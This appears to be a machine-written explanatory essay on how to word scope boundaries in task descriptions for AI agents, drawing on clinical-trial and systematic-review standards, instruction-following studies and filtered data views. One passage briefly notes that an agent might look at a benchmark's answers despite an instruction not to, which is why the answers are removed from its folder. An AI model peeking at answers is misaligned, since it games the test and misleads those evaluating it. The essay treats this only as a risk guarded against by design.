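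The most useful idea for a task description is to decide in advance how to treat items that change partway through. Suppose an agent has to report a subscriber's average monthly use of a service in 2026. She used 100 minutes a month from January to June and then cancelled. The average is 50 minutes over the whole year but 100 over the months she subscribed. E9(R1) describes a similar choice for patients who stop treatment, where researchers can use all of a patient's measurements or only those from before the patient stopped.

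The guideline also separates intercurrent events from missing data. A subscriber who cancelled has no usage in August, while a subscriber whose August record was lost has usage that is unknown. Both may appear as blanks in a spreadsheet, but a good boundary statement treats them differently.

PRISMA is more useful for defining the set. Under it, reviewers report their inclusion and exclusion criteria, every source they searched, and the date they last searched each one. It also distinguishes a study from a report of that study, since one trial can lead to several articles. An agent counting contracts needs the same distinction if the folder contains a draft, a signed copy and a scan of each contract.

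| Part of a boundary statement | ICH E9(R1) | PRISMA 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Little help | Sources searched, with dates |
| One item | Little help | Study or report |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Population | Eligibility criteria |
| Edge cases | Intercurrent events | Studies that seemed eligible but were not |
| Operation | Variable and summary | Methods of synthesis |

PRISMA's guidance on near misses is especially helpful. Reviewers should cite studies that might appear to meet the criteria but that they excluded, and explain why. Before the agent starts, a requester can likewise name two or three items that might appear to be in scope but aren't, and explain why.

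Many parts of both standards don't belong in a task description. A request to count tables, for example, doesn't need a treatment or an assessment of bias. Neither standard seems to have been tested as a template for agents' tasks, so the reason to borrow from them is that they address the same problem for people.

### "Only the body" or "not the appendices"

Anthropic and OpenAI have both advised developers to tell a model what to do instead of only what to avoid. But *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts in software code, reports that roughly 31% contain at least one negative instruction.

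The most careful comparison of wordings, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested answer length. Models answered 100 short questions, each with a required number of words for the answer. Across eleven models, 49.5% of answers had the right length when the prompt said "Answer using exactly N words", compared with 39.0% for "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 28.9% for one wording that began with "Avoid".

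This looks like strong support for the developers' advice, but a second experiment with nine of the models complicates it:

| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

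The first three are all positive, yet putting the number at the end hurt performance nearly as much as the "Avoid" wording did. In the first experiment, the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain request. Zhan and colleagues conclude that negativity alone can't explain the differences. For a boundary statement, being short and putting the limit early seem at least as important as being positive.

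Models follow some prohibitions well, particularly bans on a named word. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, included required keywords 98% of the time and left out forbidden ones 95% of the time. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), five open models avoided forbidden keywords in about 75% to 91% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in over 99%. "Leave out the section headed 'B. Survey data'" is closer to a ban on a named word than "leave out supplementary material" is, because the agent can search for the heading.

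A prohibition may also work better when it comes with an alternative. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested models playing a person with a certain attitude to risk, and found that the persona also influenced their answers on unrelated matters. An instruction that gave a scope and a default limited this influence in most of the cases measured, but a bare prohibition did so in few. On one type of task, even the better instruction worked in only three of five cases.

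None of these experiments involved an agent choosing data, so they are only indirect evidence for how to word a boundary. The searches described earlier add a reason specific to agents, since naming an unwanted subject in a query can make the search tool return more of it. A sensible wording is therefore "Count only the tables on pages 5 to 80. Use the appendices to look up definitions, but take no tables from them." It starts with what to count, then names the material most likely to cause confusion and its permitted use.

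### Borderline examples and shared definitions

A rule such as "data in rows and columns" still leaves doubtful cases. A requester who has looked through the report can settle some of them with examples: "The price grid on page 31 is a table, but the two-column list of members on page 6 isn't." If she also gives a reason, such as that the list has names but no data, the agent can apply that reason to other cases.

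There seems to be no direct test of whether such examples reduce scope errors, but *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect that they would. The researchers measured how often models met requirements the prompt didn't mention, in tasks such as planning trips and describing products. Models reliably met 41.1% of these requirements overall but only 22.9% of those that apply under a particular condition, such as warning about the weather. Borderline items are also special cases, so an agent is probably less likely to treat them as the requester wants if she doesn't mention them.

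If all the examples come from one chapter, the agent may rely on an accidental feature they share, such as a grey background, instead of the rule. Including two examples that differ only in the deciding feature would reduce this risk.

Database agents similarly need written definitions of terms such as "active customer" or "reporting period". When Liao and colleagues tested this advice, notes on the business rules clearly helped Claude Code, but it still failed about four questions in five.

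Those notes covered only the rules relevant to each question. A company would normally keep one shared glossary, and the agent would first have to find the right entry. But using the glossary's definition in the prompt, in the database and when checking the answer prevents accidental differences in the boundary between them, although all three can still be wrong if the definition is bad.

### Taking the excluded material away

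A requester can also enforce the boundary so that the agent doesn't have to remember it. She can remove the appendix from a document before giving it to the agent, or copy only the relevant rows of a spreadsheet into a new file. In a database, an administrator can create a view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table. A view called live_invoices would show only uncancelled invoices, and the agent would have permission to read the view but not the full table.

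An agent that receives only the body can't answer 23 by counting appendix tables, whether it would have misread the exclusion, lost it or overridden it. Trashchenkov likewise removes his benchmark's answers from the agent's working folder because, as he points out, nothing compels an agent to obey a written instruction not to look. Ji and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which the operating system blocks dangerous actions regardless of why the model attempts them, but they didn't test this.

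The drawback is that the excluded material may contain something the agent needs. Appendix A might list two tables in chapter 4 as withdrawn, or explain a symbol that separates estimates from measured values, and an agent without the appendix would not know. Similarly, a "clean" copy of the certification tracker in GDP.xlsx with only the main status sheet would have made the right answer impossible.

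Enforcement also moves the risk of a scope error from the agent to whoever writes the filter. If the view's filter wrongly drops invoices with a blank status, every later total omits them, and the agent can't detect the error because it never receives those rows. But the view's filter has to be written correctly only once, and its author can test it on known cases, whereas an agent may write a new filter for each question.

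Splitting the material is often a good compromise. The requester puts the body in one file and the appendices in another, and tells the agent to count only the first and use the second for reference. This preserves the definitions, and it makes a violation easier to see because the record of tool calls shows which file the counting script opened. Splitting is weaker than deletion, since the agent can still count the second file.

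No one seems to have directly measured how much any of these methods reduces scope errors. Filtering out material that can't affect the answer is almost certain to help, as long as the filter is correct. But it's hard to know that the material can't affect the answer, because someone has to read it first.

### What extra lines cost

Models follow each instruction less reliably when they have many to follow. This is the main objection to adding as many lines as possible to a boundary statement, even if each line rules out a mistake.

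*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested this with IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. At 500 words, even the best of 20 models included only 68%, and models tended to favour the earlier instructions. That result is now out of date. When Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the test in 2026, newer models could include all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of 5,000 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). Arize warns that including a named word is only one kind of instruction.

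With more varied rules, recent models do much worse. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as setting the number of words and paragraphs or requiring or banning particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, no model followed them all in more than 2% of its essays. Presenting the rules as bullet points or a table instead of plain text did not reliably improve the results.

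The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. Arize reports the share of instructions that a model followed, while Eliav reports the share of essays without a single violation. A model that follows each of 80 rules 97% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of them only about 9% of the time. Eliav's stricter measure is more relevant to a boundary, because ignoring one instruction can change the total. But ignoring an instruction about continued tables does no harm if the report doesn't contain any.

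Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a much lower limit. She tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints on a piece of writing. GPT-5.5, the best of them, satisfied all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Asking for a plan first didn't help, and a round of self-correction raised the limit by at most one constraint.

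Vasileva's constraints are far from ordinary boundary statements, though. Some demand a sentence that reads the same backwards or sentences that get steadily longer. She found that success rates fell fastest for constraints that a model has to track throughout the text, while simple bans on a word kept 89% of their original success rate with eight or more constraints. A page range is probably more like a word ban if the agent turns it into a condition in a script, because the script then applies it to every table. An agent that counts by reading has to remember the range on every page.

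Instructions can also conflict, which *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) identifies as an important cause of the decline. In the table count, a later instruction to "include all tables about the survey" would contradict the exclusion of "B. Survey data", and even a careful agent could not satisfy both.

*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of agent applications, is closer to a working agent's situation. Performance generally fell when instructions were longer or had more constraints, and the paper suggests splitting such tasks into smaller ones. An agent asked for a count could list the items, apply the exclusions, and then count what remains.

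Repeating the important lines may also help. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a study in which models had to remember requirements from earlier in a conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points on average. An agent's software could similarly restate the boundary just before the final count, but that would need its own test.

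### Which boundaries to spell out

*What Prompts Don't Say* reports how often models meet requirements when prompts include them and when prompts leave them out. With one requirement in the prompt, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average, a drop of about 14 points. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate by an average of about 23 points. The two drops come from slightly different experiments and from older models, but they suggest that a crowded prompt is usually better than a missing requirement, provided that the requirement matters.

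Many requirements don't need to be stated. For example, models met 70.7% of unstated format requirements, compared with 22.9% of unstated conditional ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues also used a program to search for the best set of requirements to state. The resulting prompts were 41% to 45% shorter than prompts with 19 requirements, and accuracy across all the requirements rose by about 4 points. The model was Llama 3.3 70B, which is fairly weak and probably gained more from a shorter prompt than a current model would.

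A line is worth adding to the task description when a careful reader could plausibly misread the scope, the misreading would change the answer, and the agent can't easily find out which reading is right. The exact source nearly always deserves a line, because choosing the wrong file makes all the later work useless. So do exclusions of items that look as if they belong, such as appendix tables or cancelled invoices. Edge cases deserve one if the requester knows they occur in the material or has seen an agent get them wrong. An instruction to report unclear items is also worthwhile, since it covers cases the requester couldn't foresee.

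More requirements are worth writing down when a task runs every month. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that a newer version was almost twice as likely to get much worse at an unstated requirement as at a stated one. An agent that leaves out cancelled invoices without being told to may stop doing so after an update. If the rule rarely changes, a filtered view or a prepared file is safer than another line in the prompt, but someone has to check that the filter removes nothing the agent needs.

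A single count of the tables doesn't need most of the hundred-word version. About thirty words cover the likely mistakes: "Count the tables in the body of report-2026-final.pdf, pages 5 to 80. A table that runs over two pages is one table. List each one with its page number." This version doesn't mention the text box, but a capable agent will probably recognise the table inside it if the agent's software shows it the box.
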